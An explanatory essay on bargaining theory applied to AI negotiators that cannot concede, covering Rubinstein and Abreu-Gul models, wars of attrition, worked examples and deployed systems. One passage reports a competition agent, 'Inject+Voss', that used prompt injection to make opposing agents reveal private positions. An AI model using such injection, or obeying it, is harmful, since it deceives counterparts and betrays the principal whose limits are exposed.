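# Hard-coded and transparently committed AI negotiators: what bargaining theory predicts and what the evidence shows

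## What makes an AI negotiator an inflexible type?

An AI negotiator is a program that bargains over a price or a contract for a person or firm, its principal. Many can soften their demands as talks go on, but others cannot because their code or instructions forbid it. Some of these inflexible programs can show the other side that they cannot give way. Economists have long studied bargainers who never give way, mostly assuming they are rare, but anyone can make one in software and copy it. Such a program may get its principal a better price than a more flexible one would, but it may also lose a sale that would have benefited both sides.

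Suppose a woman is selling a printer that is worth €60 to her, and a man would pay up to €100 for it. Her program can't go below €85, and his can't go above €75. At €80 each of them would be €20 better off than with no sale, but neither program can agree to that price. Each program repeats its limit until the talks end without a sale.

The €60 and the €100 are the principals' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The €40 between them is the surplus, the value that exists only if the two sides agree. Bargaining theory usually sets the surplus to 1 and measures everything else as a share of it. A party's demand, written α, is the share it asks for. A price of €85 would give the seller €25 of the €40, so her program demands 0.625, and by the same arithmetic so does the buyer's. Two demands are incompatible if they add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.25. The result is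 an impasse, in which talks end without a deal although one would have benefited both sides. The seller would rather have €70 than no sale, because her reservation value is €60 and not the €85 in her program, but the program has no way to act on that preference.

Parties who reach a deal can still lose value by taking longer to reach it, because the printer ages or the buyer needs it now. Economists model this loss with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A surplus of 1 agreed one round later is worth only δ today. With δ = 0.9, each round of haggling reduces the remaining value by a tenth.

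### When both sides can concede

The standard benchmark is the model in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each knows how much the other loses by waiting, which economists call complete information. In Rubinstein's solution, the players agree at once, and their patience determines the split.

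Suppose both players have a discount factor of δ = 0.9. Whoever answers a proposal can refuse it and become the proposer one round later, so she will accept anything worth at least 0.9 of a proposer's share. The proposer has no reason to offer more. If x is the proposer's share, then x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. For any shared δ, it is 1/(1 + δ). The other player accepts the remaining 0.47 in the first round, since waiting would bring her nothing better. A seller of the printer who made the first offer would get about €81. If the buyer were less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the seller's share would rise to 0.71 and the price to about €89. Rubinstein also treats the case where each round costs a player a fixed sum. In that case, an opening player with the lower cost takes the whole pie.

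Either player could announce that she will refuse anything below 0.8. If the other believed her, he would give in, and neither could then gain by changing strategy alone. Rubinstein's solution rules out such threats because the player would not carry them out. If she were offered 0.75, she would do better to accept than to wait a round for 0.8, because the delay would reduce its value to 0.72. This reasoning assumes that she is free to accept the lower offer, so it does not apply to a program that has no means of breaking its commitment.

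The benchmark's predictions depend on its exact assumptions. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, points out that the split changes if one player may make two offers in a row. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* shows that fully rational players with no private information can still delay agreement if they are patient enough and their payoffs during the disagreement depend on a further game between them. So a long negotiation is not by itself evidence that one party cannot concede.

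### When one side cannot

Most later work builds on the model in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), in which a single number α between 0 and 1 completely describes an inflexible type. This type always demands α, accepts any offer that gives it α or more, and rejects every smaller offer. Abreu and Gul took the idea from the "r-insistent strategy" in Roger Myerson's 1991 textbook on game theory. They call the type "irrational", and Pei calls it "committed". "Irrational" describes only how the party bargains, but a principal may have had excellent reasons for sending such a negotiator.

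The other side does not know whether it faces an inflexible type or a flexible agent (the "rational type" of the economics papers), which concedes when that serves it better. It assigns probability z to the party being inflexible and 1 − z to it being flexible. There may be several inflexible types with different demands. If z is 0.1 and half of the inflexible types demand 0.6, the chance of facing one that demands 0.6 is 0.05.

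Earlier models of bargaining under uncertainty dealt mostly with doubt about facts, such as the seller's costs or the buyer's valuation. In Abreu and Gul's model, each side is unsure whether the other can move from its demand. The buyer in the example may know that the printer is worth €60 to the seller and still not know whether her program can go below €85. A flexible seller can therefore quote €85 too and hope that he takes her for an inflexible one. When both sides do this, the talks become a war of attrition, in which each side loses by waiting but holds out in the hope that the other gives in first.

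By this definition, a price floor does not quite make a program an inflexible type. A program with a floor of €85 might open at €110 and come down in steps, so it is flexible above the floor. This makes no difference if the buyer's program stops at €75, but it matters if the buyer would go to €95, because the program that opened high may well sell at €95, while a strict inflexible type asks for €85 from the start.

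### Where AI agents already negotiate

Companies have begun to let software bargain for them. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) gives more detail on retail. Pactum, a vendor, claims on its website that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Gain, a company in Tel Aviv, sells a "digital co-worker" that negotiates with suppliers whom a retailer's own staff may not have dealt with recently. Much of this comes from the vendors.

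In these cases, software negotiates for only one side. Negotiation between agents is newer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) mentions agents that negotiate legal contracts with each other. It also mentions Agent2Agent, a message standard Google announced in April 2025 that lets agents of different firms find each other, hand over tasks and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations had adopted the standard by 2026. That is the number of adopters, not negotiations, and the standard contains nothing about whether the resulting bargains are efficient or fair.

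Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the best-documented market with agents on both sides, a small one in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

### Where the inflexibility comes from

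An AI negotiator can stick to its demand because of a rule in its code, an instruction in its prompt, a tendency from its training, or a limit that the principal puts on its authority.

The simplest inflexible type is a hard-coded agent, a negotiating program whose maker has fixed its demand in advance and which cannot concede. Programs in the 1990s already computed each new offer with a formula that took in the deadline and the other side's behaviour, and setting the rate of concession in such a formula to zero produces a hard-coded agent. Code can also impose a fixed demand on a language model. Albayaydh and Zhao built a software layer that checks every message an agent writes against the rules of the bargaining protocol before it is sent. They built it to keep the talks orderly, but the same layer could enforce a price floor. The agent could then not go below the floor, even if the counterpart's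 argument persuaded the model, because the layer would block the offer.

An instruction in a prompt constrains an agent less strictly, because the model has to interpret it. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 participants designed agents by writing prompts, and the agents then took part in 180,098 negotiations with each other. The researchers scored each design from 0 to 100 for dominance (assertive, firm or forceful behaviour). A prompt can ask for firmness in general or name a number, and Project Deal suggests that the number matters more. Some of the employees told their agents to negotiate hard. Those sellers' items sold for roughly $6 more, but the sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive buyers did not pay less either. Anthropic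 doubts that the agents were simply bad at following instructions, because one of them spoke as a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked. This was a pilot with volunteers from a single office, so it cannot rule out an effect elsewhere.

A model can also be firm or soft without anyone having asked for it. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest a possible explanation for softness. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to favour agreeable answers, so a model may learn to be agreeable and concede too early. But the same paper also cites studies in which language models were firm. These studies used the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. The models tended to reject low offers unless the researchers told them to act as pure maximisers. A model that rejects a tenth of the surplus when the alternative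 is zero responds to that offer as an inflexible type would. Habits also differ between models. In an auction where truthful bidding was the best strategy, one of Albayaydh and Zhao's two models bid its exact valuation in all 30 trials and the other in only one, under the same rules.

Limits on negotiators' authority are much older than AI. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, studied negotiators who arrive with an offer they cannot change during the meeting, for example because they must first consult their principals. Both sides make their offers simultaneously, and if the offers are incompatible, they get one more round. A first-round agreement holds only if it gives each player more than that player's discount factor. A player due less could refuse in the hope of getting more in the second round. The other player would interpret the refusal that way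 and give in, so the first-round agreement would fail. When the surplus is 1, no split can satisfy both players if their discount factors add up to more than 1. Patient negotiators therefore end up with delay or worse, even though neither is hiding anything about costs or values. The result depends heavily on the assumption that players interpret refusals this way, and in Dekel's own three-round example an efficient agreement is still possible. Even so, the result shows that an agent can cause delay without being stubborn, simply because it must consult its principal before changing an offer.

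Firms that buy AI negotiators set similar limits. In *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, 鲍 reports how the chief executive of Lio, a start-up, describes its purchasing agents. At first, an agent only proposes each move for a human to approve. As clients come to trust it, they raise the size of purchase it may negotiate alone from thousands of dollars to tens and then hundreds of thousands. This cap determines when a human has to step in, not what the agent demands, but an agent that cannot reach that human in time is stuck with its last offer.

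### How common, how visible, how revocable

The same fixed demand can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how common inflexible agents are, whether others can tell which agents are inflexible, and whether anyone can revoke the commitment.

Abreu and Gul concentrate on the case where z is tiny, though they grant that in many settings it may not be. Among human bargainers, z is the chance of meeting an unusually obstinate person. With software it could be larger, because a single default setting can reach every customer of a vendor, and one buyer's bot can negotiate with thousands of suppliers. Albayaydh and Zhao expect that whatever habits the models happen to have will become standard practice as agents spread. If one party in a hundred is inflexible, both sides are inflexible in one negotiation out of 10,000, but if half are, this happens in one out of four.

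In Abreu and Gul's model, the other side sees the demand but not the type behind it, so at first an inflexible program looks just like a flexible one that is bluffing. A commitment is transparent if the other side can check it before deciding how to respond. Agents can also be exposed against their principals' wishes. PYMNTS describes "Inject+Voss", an entry in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, which used prompt injection (instructions hidden in an ordinary message) to trick opposing agents into revealing their private positions. A buyer who extracts a floor of €65 from a program quoting €85 knows that the €85 is a bluff.

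Whether an AI negotiator's commitment can be revoked depends on the people around the program as much as on its code. In Project Deal, no employee could intervene once trading had begun, which Anthropic does not recommend for real deployments. Commercial systems tend to let a human intervene. Duvo.ai, a European company, works out a range of prices that a retailer should be willing to pay for each product, then accepts or rejects suppliers' proposals on the retailer's behalf. Modern Retail reports that if a supplier is angry or turns down too many offers, the software alerts the retailer and a human responds. A supplier who learns of this has a reason to keep turning down offers until the human steps in.

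## How does bargaining run when either side may be unable to concede?

A supplier who keeps rejecting offers from a retailer's software is betting that the retailer can still concede. Both sides make this kind of bet in Abreu and Gul's model, which predicts how long they hold out and which side is more likely to concede first.

### From demands to a waiting game

One party opens with a demand. A flexible agent chooses its demand by picking an inflexible type to copy. The second party either accepts or makes an incompatible counter-demand. If it makes a counter-demand, either side can then end the talks at any time by conceding, which means taking what the other's demand leaves.

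In the printer example, suppose the seller quotes €84 and the buyer offers €76, so each demands 60% of the €40 surplus. Whoever concedes gains €16, and the other gains €24. If neither ever concedes, both get nothing.

Abreu and Gul prove that when both sides can make offers frequently, a party that departs from its demand does about as badly as one that concedes outright. The model can therefore leave out other offers, such as proposing €80 or coming down by a euro to see what happens, even though these seem to be most of what negotiators do.

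Their proof builds on a one-sided version in Myerson's textbook, in which the buyer is known to be flexible but the seller may be an inflexible type that demands 0.6. Myerson showed that if offers come often enough, the two agree almost at once and the seller gets 0.6. This holds however small the chance that she is inflexible, and whichever side is more patient.

The reason is that the buyer cannot hold out for ever. If the seller never moves, he eventually becomes convinced that she can't, so there is some last moment by which he gives in. Pei considers the round just before it. The buyer loses a little by waiting one more round, so waiting is worthwhile only if the seller may accept less than her demand in the meantime. She will accept hardly any less, because she can have the full 0.6 one round later. His possible gain is therefore small too, and it covers his loss only if he thinks she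 will accept with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. If she then refuses, he has to raise his estimate of the probability that she is inflexible by at least two thirds. Similar reasoning applies to earlier rounds, so repeated refusals eventually convince him that she is inflexible. When a round takes seconds, this happens very quickly. A flexible seller can foresee this, so she refuses everything below 0.6.

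Now suppose that either party may be inflexible, and the buyer is the first to show that he isn't, by offering €80. He is then in the position of Myerson's buyer, and the price goes to €84, so he might as well have accepted €84 at the start. Because the same is true of the seller, each party's only real options are to hold out or concede.

In Abreu and Gul's model, where either side may be unable to concede, the order and timing of offers don't affect the split as long as both sides can make offers frequently. Abreu and Gul point out that in Rubinstein's model, the split depends on how long each player's refusals hold up the talks, even if all the delays are tiny. If the buyer and seller are equally patient and the wait after the seller's refusals is half as long as the wait after the buyer's, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus. A program would therefore gain an advantage by returning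 counter-offers faster than a human in Rubinstein's model, but not in Abreu and Gul's.

The argument works only if inflexible types accept nothing below their demand. Abreu and Gul give a counterexample in which a type asks for one share but would accept anything above four fifths of it. If the seller's program asks for 0.6 but would settle for 0.48, the buyer can offer slightly more than 0.48. The program accepts, while a flexible seller who could get 0.5 under complete information refuses. Her refusal reveals that she is flexible, but she still gets 0.5, so revealing flexibility is no longer the same as conceding. The model therefore suits a strictly hard-coded agent better than one that works within a range of prices, as Duvo.ai's software does.

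### How fast each side gives in

In equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing its strategy alone, each party concedes at random, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. The timing has to be unpredictable because a buyer who knew that the seller would give in on Friday would not concede on Thursday.

The seller gains €16 if she concedes now and €24 if the buyer concedes first. Waiting costs her r × €16 per week, where r is her discount rate, the rate at which the surplus loses value to her. If it loses a tenth of its value each week (δ = 0.9), r is about 0.105 per week. If the buyer concedes at rate λ, waiting is worth λ × €8 per week to her, since she gains €8 more when he concedes than when she does. The cost and benefit of waiting are equal when λ = 2r.

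For any two incompatible demands, the rate at which party i concedes is

λ_i = r_j(1 − α_i) / (α_i + α_j − 1).

The numerator is what the other party, j, loses per unit of time by not accepting the share 1 − α_i that i offers. The denominator is the extra share j gets if i concedes first. Party i's rate depends on j's discount rate because i has to concede just fast enough to make waiting worthwhile for j.

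When both sides demand 0.6 and have the same discount rate, r, each concedes at rate 2r. If the surplus shrinks by a tenth each week, each side has a 19 per cent chance of conceding during any week that the talks last, and half of all talks end within 12 days. Each flexible agent expects a payoff of 0.4, because conceding at once is one of its best options and brings exactly that.

Together the two flexible agents expect 0.8, so they lose a fifth of the surplus to delay. Abreu and Gul put the general loss in the symmetric case, including the inflexible types, at more than 2α − 1. Very little of this loss comes from impasse, which occurs with probability z².

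The inflexible type does slightly worse than the flexible agents that copy it, because it keeps holding out even when the other side will never concede. With z at 0.01, its expected payoff is 0.3996, against 0.4 for the flexible agents. A principal who sends a hard-coded agent into these talks with a demand of 0.6 therefore expects no more than she would get by conceding immediately.

### The race to be believed

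Only flexible agents concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more it looks like an inflexible type. A party's reputation is the other side's current estimate of the probability that it is inflexible. This starts at z and, if the party concedes at rate λ, grows to z·e^(λt) by time t. In the example with two demands of 0.6 and a z of 0.01, each reputation reaches 8 per cent after ten weeks, 68 per cent after twenty, and 100 per cent just before the end of week 22. In general, if a party has no chance of conceding at the very start, its reputation reaches 100 per cent at time T_i = −ln z_i/λ_i.

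Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose the seller's reputation reached certainty first, while the buyer might still be flexible. A flexible buyer would concede that day, since he would gain nothing by waiting for a seller who will never concede. A flexible seller would expect this and stop conceding shortly before, to get the higher price. But the buyer was willing to wait during those last days only because she might concede, so he would concede earlier, and the steady pattern of concession would break down. The contest therefore ends at T = min(T_1, T_2), the shorter of the two times. If neither party has conceded by then, both are inflexible and they reach an impasse.

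*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) compares this to a race in which the slower party needs a head start. It gets one by conceding at the beginning with some probability. If it does not concede then, its reputation jumps, because the other side has reason to think it more likely to be inflexible. Only one party can do this, because if both might concede in the first instant, each would rather wait a moment to see whether the other does. When both sides have the same z, the slower party j concedes at the start with probability 1 − z^(1 − λ_j/λ_i).

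Suppose the seller lowers her demand to 0.55, a price of €82, while the buyer still offers €76. With z = 0.01 on each side and equal discount rates, her concession rate is 3r and his is about 2.67r. Her reputation for being unable to concede would take 14.6 weeks to reach certainty and his would take 16.4, so he concedes at once with probability 0.40. If he doesn't, his reputation jumps from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent, just enough for it to reach certainty at the same time as hers.

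| | Both demand 0.6 | Seller demands 0.55, buyer 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's concession rate | 2r | 3r |
| Buyer's concession rate | 2r | 2.67r |
| Chance that the buyer concedes at once | 0 | 0.40 |
| Flexible seller's expected share | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Flexible buyer's expected share | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The seller expects to get more by asking for less. Her lower demand leaves the buyer 0.45 instead of 0.40 if he concedes, so he loses more with each week he waits. A flexible seller therefore has to concede faster to keep him waiting, which makes a seller who has held out for a week more likely to be inflexible. The buyer also gains, because he can take 0.45 at any time.

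Patience makes a larger difference than this small change in demand. If both sides demand 0.6 but the surplus loses a fifth of its value each week for the buyer and a tenth for the seller, the buyer concedes at once with probability 0.91. The initial probability z has a weaker effect because only its logarithm enters the calculation. Doubling a party's z from 0.01 to 0.02 shortens its time to certainty by 15 per cent, whereas doubling the other side's discount rate halves that time.

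A war of attrition gives much stranger predictions when both players are known to be flexible than when either might not be. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, shows this for two players who compete for a prize and lose utility for as long as they continue. In one equilibrium, the first player always gives in and the second always continues. In another, both give in at random, and the player who values the prize less wins more often, because the other has to concede faster to keep that player indifferent between continuing and giving in. Even a small chance that players are inflexible leaves only one equilibrium, in which the player who values the prize less no longer has this advantage.

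### Choosing which demand to copy

So far each side has had only one inflexible type to copy. If there are several, a flexible agent has to choose which to copy, and a demand becomes less convincing as more flexible agents copy it. Suppose again that z is 0.1 and that half of the inflexible types demand 0.6. If every flexible agent also demanded 0.6, only about 5 per cent of the parties making that demand would be inflexible. If only one flexible agent in ten did so, the share would be 36 per cent.

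If too many flexible agents copy the same demand, copying it stops being worthwhile. In equilibrium, they spread across several demands that yield the same payoff, and no other demand would yield more. Abreu and Gul prove that only one distribution of outcomes is consistent with these conditions.

### When inflexible types are very rare

If z is close to zero on both sides, the race lasts a long time. Reputations grow exponentially, so over a long race even a small difference in concession rates outweighs any fixed difference in starting reputations. The slower party then needs a very large head start, so it concedes at the outset almost every time.

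Convergence to this limit can be slow. When the seller demands 0.55 and the buyer demands 0.6, the buyer concedes at once with probability 0.40 if z is one in a hundred. That probability rises to 0.64 if z is one in 10,000, 0.78 if it is one in a million and 0.95 if it is one in a trillion. The limit can therefore be a poor approximation unless inflexible negotiators are far rarer than any realistic estimate, at least when the two demands are this similar.

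In the limit, each side i has one demand, r_j/(r_i + r_j), that ensures it is never the slower to concede. Its concession rate is then proportional to r_j(1 − α_i), which equals r_i·r_j/(r_i + r_j). Any incompatible demand by j leaves i less than r_j/(r_i + r_j), so j's rate, proportional to r_i(1 − α_j), is lower, and j concedes at once. Both sides can secure their shares this way, and the shares add up to 1, so none of the surplus is lost to delay.

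Abreu and Gul's best-known result is that as z goes to zero, delay disappears and patience alone determines the split. This requires a wide enough range of inflexible types that each side can copy one whose demand is close to the share its patience earns. Equally patient parties get half each. If the surplus shrinks by a tenth each week for the seller and by a fifth for the buyer, the seller gets 0.68 of it and the printer sells for about €87. Rubinstein's model gives the same split when offers are frequent.

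The two probabilities also have to shrink at comparable rates. If one side's probability z goes to zero while the other's stays fixed, the second side gets the largest demand made by any of its inflexible types. A human whom everyone knows to be flexible would be in the first side's weak position against a program that has even a modest chance of being hard-coded.

In the example with two demands of 0.6, delay consumes a fifth of the surplus however small z is. The two parties concede at the same rate, so neither has to concede at the outset. Compte and Jehiel found a similar lasting loss in a symmetric model in 1995. The example is consistent with the limit result because it gives each side only one demand to copy. If a type demanding 0.55 were also available, a flexible agent facing a demand of 0.6 could copy it and, as z went to zero, expect nearly 0.55 instead of 0.40. With a rich set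 of types, this undercutting continues until the demands are almost compatible.

Even without a rich set, the delay persists only if r_1/(1 − α_1) exactly equals r_2/(1 − α_2). Abreu and Gul treat such a tie as a coincidence that the slightest change in a demand or a discount rate would remove. Among people it probably is a coincidence, but two firms that buy the same negotiating program with the same default demand will tie if they also have the same discount rate.

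### Other kinds of inflexibility

Software can follow more complicated rules than a single fixed demand, such as becoming more aggressive over time or responding to the other side's concessions. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, allow inflexible types that follow such rules and give both sides the same discount rate. They find that as z, the probability that a player is inflexible, goes to zero, a flexible player still does well by copying a type that asks for the same share in every round. When nothing else is at stake during the talks, that share is half. The result assumes that inflexible types truthfully announce their rule at the start, and Fanning and Wolitzky stress how much it depends on this assumption.

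In Kambe's 1999 variant, each party chooses any demand it likes and only afterwards, with probability z, becomes stuck with it. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that the parties choose demands that add up to exactly the whole surplus and lead to a tie in the race, so they agree immediately. If they are equally patient and one has a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck while the other has a 1 per cent chance, the first gets two thirds of the surplus. Pei asks why negotiators would not know whether they were committed when they chose their demands. Kambe's assumption roughly fits a principal who writes a number into a prompt without knowing whether the model will stick to it under pressure.

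### How people bargain in practice

Field studies support the model only in part. According to Wolitzky's survey, strikes over union contracts become more frequent and longer when the parties are more uncertain about each other's private information, as theories of bargaining under uncertainty predict. But the strikes rarely end with one side conceding completely, which is how every deal in a war of attrition ends. Records of offers on sites such as eBay also show significant delay, but with more compromise and more permanent disagreement than the theory predicts. Many of the offers split the difference, which a flexible agent in Abreu and Gul's model avoids doing because it would reveal that the agent can concede.

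## What changes when inflexible negotiators are common?

Real bargaining may fit the theory poorly because inflexible bargainers are more common than its best-known results assume. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) cites two kinds of evidence for treating z as sizeable. On eBay's Best Offer platform, only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement, and many end with no deal. In a 2015 laboratory experiment by Embrey and colleagues, people playing Abreu and Gul's game allowed for obstinate opponents, as the theory predicts, but demanded more and held out longer than it predicts. Neither finding measures z, because some eBay talks fail when the buyer values the item less than the seller does, and laboratory subjects may hold out from pride. Still, the model would predict hardly any permanent disagreement if z were one in a million.

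Much of the theory holds at any z, including the single equilibrium outcome and the irrelevance of the order and timing of offers. Abreu and Gul also prove that, at any z, a side that is far more patient than the other can get its greediest demand from any flexible opponent. The reassuring results, that delay disappears and that patience alone determines the split, hold only as z approaches zero. Who states a demand first also stops mattering only in this limit.

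### Shorter contests, more impasses

Suppose again that the buyer and seller of the printer each demand 0.6 of the surplus, and that the surplus shrinks by a tenth each week. The table shows what happens as z rises on both sides. The figures are calculated from Abreu and Gul's formulas and do not appear in their paper.

| z on each side | Chance of impasse | Last possible concession | Inflexible agent's expected share | Both sides' expected total |
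|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 21.9 weeks | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 10.9 weeks | 0.387 | 0.797 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 5.7 weeks | 0.334 | 0.761 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3 weeks | 0.259 | 0.659 |

As the share of inflexible agents, z, grows, the chance of impasse, z², rises steeply, but successful talks end sooner. Both sides concede at the same rate as before, but each starts out more inclined to believe that the other will never move, so holding out convinces them sooner, after −ln z/(2r) weeks. If half of all agents are inflexible, one that has held out for three and a half weeks is certainly inflexible.

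As z rises, shorter contests at first almost offset the losses from more frequent impasses. At z = 0.01, the two sides together lose 0.20 of the surplus, almost entirely through delay. Raising z to 0.1 makes an impasse a hundred times as likely but increases their combined loss by only 0.003. At z = 0.5, they lose 0.34, of which 0.25 comes from impasse and 0.09 from delay.

A flexible agent still expects 0.4 in every row, so the principals of inflexible agents bear all of the extra loss. An inflexible agent does as well as a flexible one until the last possible concession, when a flexible agent would concede and take 0.4 of the remaining surplus, while an inflexible one gets nothing. Talks get that far only if the other side is also inflexible, which has probability z, and by then the surplus has shrunk to √z times its original value. The inflexible agent's expected share is therefore 0.4(1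 − z^1.5). Averaged over both types, the two sides' expected total is 0.8(1 − z^2.5).

A higher z also reduces the benefit of lowering one's demand. When the seller demands 0.55 and the buyer 0.6, the chance that the buyer concedes at once falls from 0.40 at z = 0.01 to 0.23 at z = 0.1 and 0.125 at z = 0.3. The seller's faster concession rate still builds her reputation more quickly than his, but bargaining ends sooner at higher z, so this advantage has less time to matter. A flexible seller who lowers her demand from 0.6 to 0.55 gains 0.06 of the surplus at z = 0.01 but only 0.019 at z = 0.3. Such undercutting removes delay when inflexible types are very rare, so delay is harder to remove when they are common.

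### Why principals might still send them

An inflexible agent never does better than a flexible one when opponents hold the same beliefs about both, but it may need fewer resources. Abreu and Sethi (2001), in *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining*, assume that flexible bargainers incur a small payoff penalty for their sophistication, and ask which mixes of types could survive evolutionary competition. A stable population must include inflexible types, however small the penalty. Their share is greatest when bargaining wastes either almost none or almost all of the surplus.

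In the printer example, an inflexible agent gives up 0.0004 of the surplus at z = 0.01, or less than two cents. If a flexible agent cost an extra 1 per cent of the surplus to run, or 40 cents, principals would do better with inflexible agents until about 9 per cent of all agents were inflexible. Above that share, the expected loss from impasse would exceed the 40 cents saved. These figures assume that 0.6 is the only demand an inflexible agent can make.

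A firm that runs many agents can also benefit from making some of them inflexible because this makes the others more convincing. Suppose a seller and a buyer each use many agents, all of which demand 0.6, and each firm hard-codes 10 per cent of its agents. Each firm knows the other's percentage but can't tell which agents are hard-coded. If the seller hard-codes 30 per cent instead, the buyer's agents start with a weaker reputation for inflexibility and have to concede at once with probability two thirds. The expected payoff of the seller's flexible agents then rises from 0.4 to 0.533, and even its inflexible agents have an expected payoff of 0.511.

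| Share of agents hard-coded | Seller's average | Buyer's average | Chance of impasse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on both sides | 0.399 | 0.399 | 1% |
| Seller 30%, buyer 10% | 0.527 | 0.393 | 3% |
| 30% on both sides | 0.380 | 0.380 | 9% |

If the buyer raises its own share of inflexible agents to 30 per cent, flexible agents on both sides are back to 0.4 and nearly one negotiation in ten ends in impasse. The buyer's average also falls, from 0.393 to 0.380, so it loses by matching the seller, though it would gain by overtaking it. By the same arithmetic, a firm gains by overtaking its rival as long as fewer than about 39 per cent of the rival's agents are inflexible. Against a higher share, it does best to keep all its agents flexible and accept 0.4. The contest could therefore end with one firm hard-coding many agents and the other giving way, but only if the firm that gives way knows what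 the other has done. If neither knows the other's choice, both may end up with a high share of inflexible agents.

The two firms also lose less of the surplus when their reputations are unequal. They lose 0.08 in the middle row, compared with 0.20 in the first, because most of the talks end immediately. But the side with the stronger reputation has an incentive to ask for more. If the seller's agents demanded 0.7 and had the same reputation at that demand, a flexible agent's expected payoff would be 0.551. In Abreu and Gul's model, a flexible party responding to a demand from an opponent with a low enough reputation always imitates its own greediest inflexible type.

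### When the principal chooses the fixed demand

So far, the inflexible agents' demand has been fixed at 0.6. A principal who knows that her agent can't concede would want to choose its demand with that in mind, and 0.6 is a bad choice when many other agents also demand 0.6. At z = 0.3, such an agent's expected payoff is 0.334. If it demanded only 0.4, everyone would agree immediately and it would get 0.4.

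Sanktjohanser (2025), in *Optimally Stubborn*, builds this choice into the model. Each player privately learns whether it will be able to concede. Both then state their demands simultaneously, and incompatible demands lead to a war of attrition. One of her examples is Theresa May, who set public "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations and knew better than her counterparts how much political damage she would suffer at home if she crossed them. A principal who hard-codes an agent is in a similar position, since she chooses its demand knowing that it will be unable to concede.

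A party that can concede risks little by asking for too much, because it can give in later, whereas a party that can't concede may lose the deal. Inflexible players can therefore end up making the smaller demands. In one of Sanktjohanser's equilibria, half of the players are inflexible and demand a third of the surplus, while the flexible players demand four fifths. Two inflexible players agree at once and expect half each. A flexible player who meets an inflexible one gives in immediately and gets two thirds. Players fight only when both are flexible, and each then expects a fifth.

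In this equilibrium, flexible players expect 0.433 of the surplus overall, and inflexible players expect 0.417. No talks end in impasse. On average, the two sides together keep 0.85 of the surplus, compared with 0.66 in the example where both demand 0.6 and z is also one half. Holding out is a sign that a player can concede here, whereas in Abreu and Gul's model it suggests that the player cannot.

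This is only one of many equilibria. In another of Sanktjohanser's examples, z is 0.1 and both types choose at random between demanding a third of the surplus and demanding four fifths. Flexible players demand four fifths 62 per cent of the time and inflexible players 77 per cent. A player who demanded four fifths concedes at once with probability 0.72 to one who demanded a third, but two players who both demanded four fifths hold out against each other for a long time. The expected payoff is 0.371 for flexible players and 0.362 for inflexible players, so about a quarter of the surplus is lost.

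Flexible and inflexible players are both willing to choose between the same two demands, even though only flexible players can back down. Being unable to back down matters only once a player is sure that the other side is also inflexible. High demands make both sides concede slowly, so that point comes too late to have much effect on the value of the talks today. A higher demand is riskier for an inflexible player, but it also postpones the harm from being inflexible.

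When z is small, equilibria of this kind can give players any payoff between zero and a half. The wasteful ones persist because players take an unexpected demand as a sign of flexibility and don't concede to it, so nobody gains by trying a more moderate demand. Sanktjohanser shows that this depends on players being completely certain that whoever makes an unexpected demand is flexible. If they had to allow some chance that any unexpected demand came from an inflexible player, the only symmetric equilibrium in which both types make the same demands would be the one where everyone asks for half.

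As z, the share of inflexible players, approaches 1, the possible outcomes become more extreme. If flexible and inflexible players make the same demands, either everyone asks for half and agrees at once, or the inflexible players ask for nearly everything and almost nobody gets anything. Demands of a third and four fifths are no longer an equilibrium at z = 0.9, because an inflexible player would rather ask for a fifth, which is compatible with both demands, than risk deadlock with another inflexible player. If the two types make different demands, the inflexible players' demand approaches half. The theory therefore allows for a market made up mostly of hard-coded agents to work either very well or hardly at all.

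### When both agents are copies

In these models, one side's inflexibility is independent of the other's. This assumption is poor when both sides use the same AI system, because whatever makes one copy inflexible probably affects the other too. If 30 per cent of agents are inflexible and each meets only copies with the same settings, impasse occurs in 30 per cent of talks, compared with 9 per cent if inflexibility were independent.

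However, such copies have no reason to bluff. A flexible agent that knows it faces a copy knows that the copy is flexible too, and the copy knows the same about it, so they agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. The two sides' expected total is 1 − z. At z = 0.1 this is 0.90, compared with 0.797 for independent agents, and at z = 0.3 it is 0.70, compared with 0.761. Sharing a system therefore raises the expected total if fewer than about 22 per cent of agents are inflexible, and lowers it if more are.

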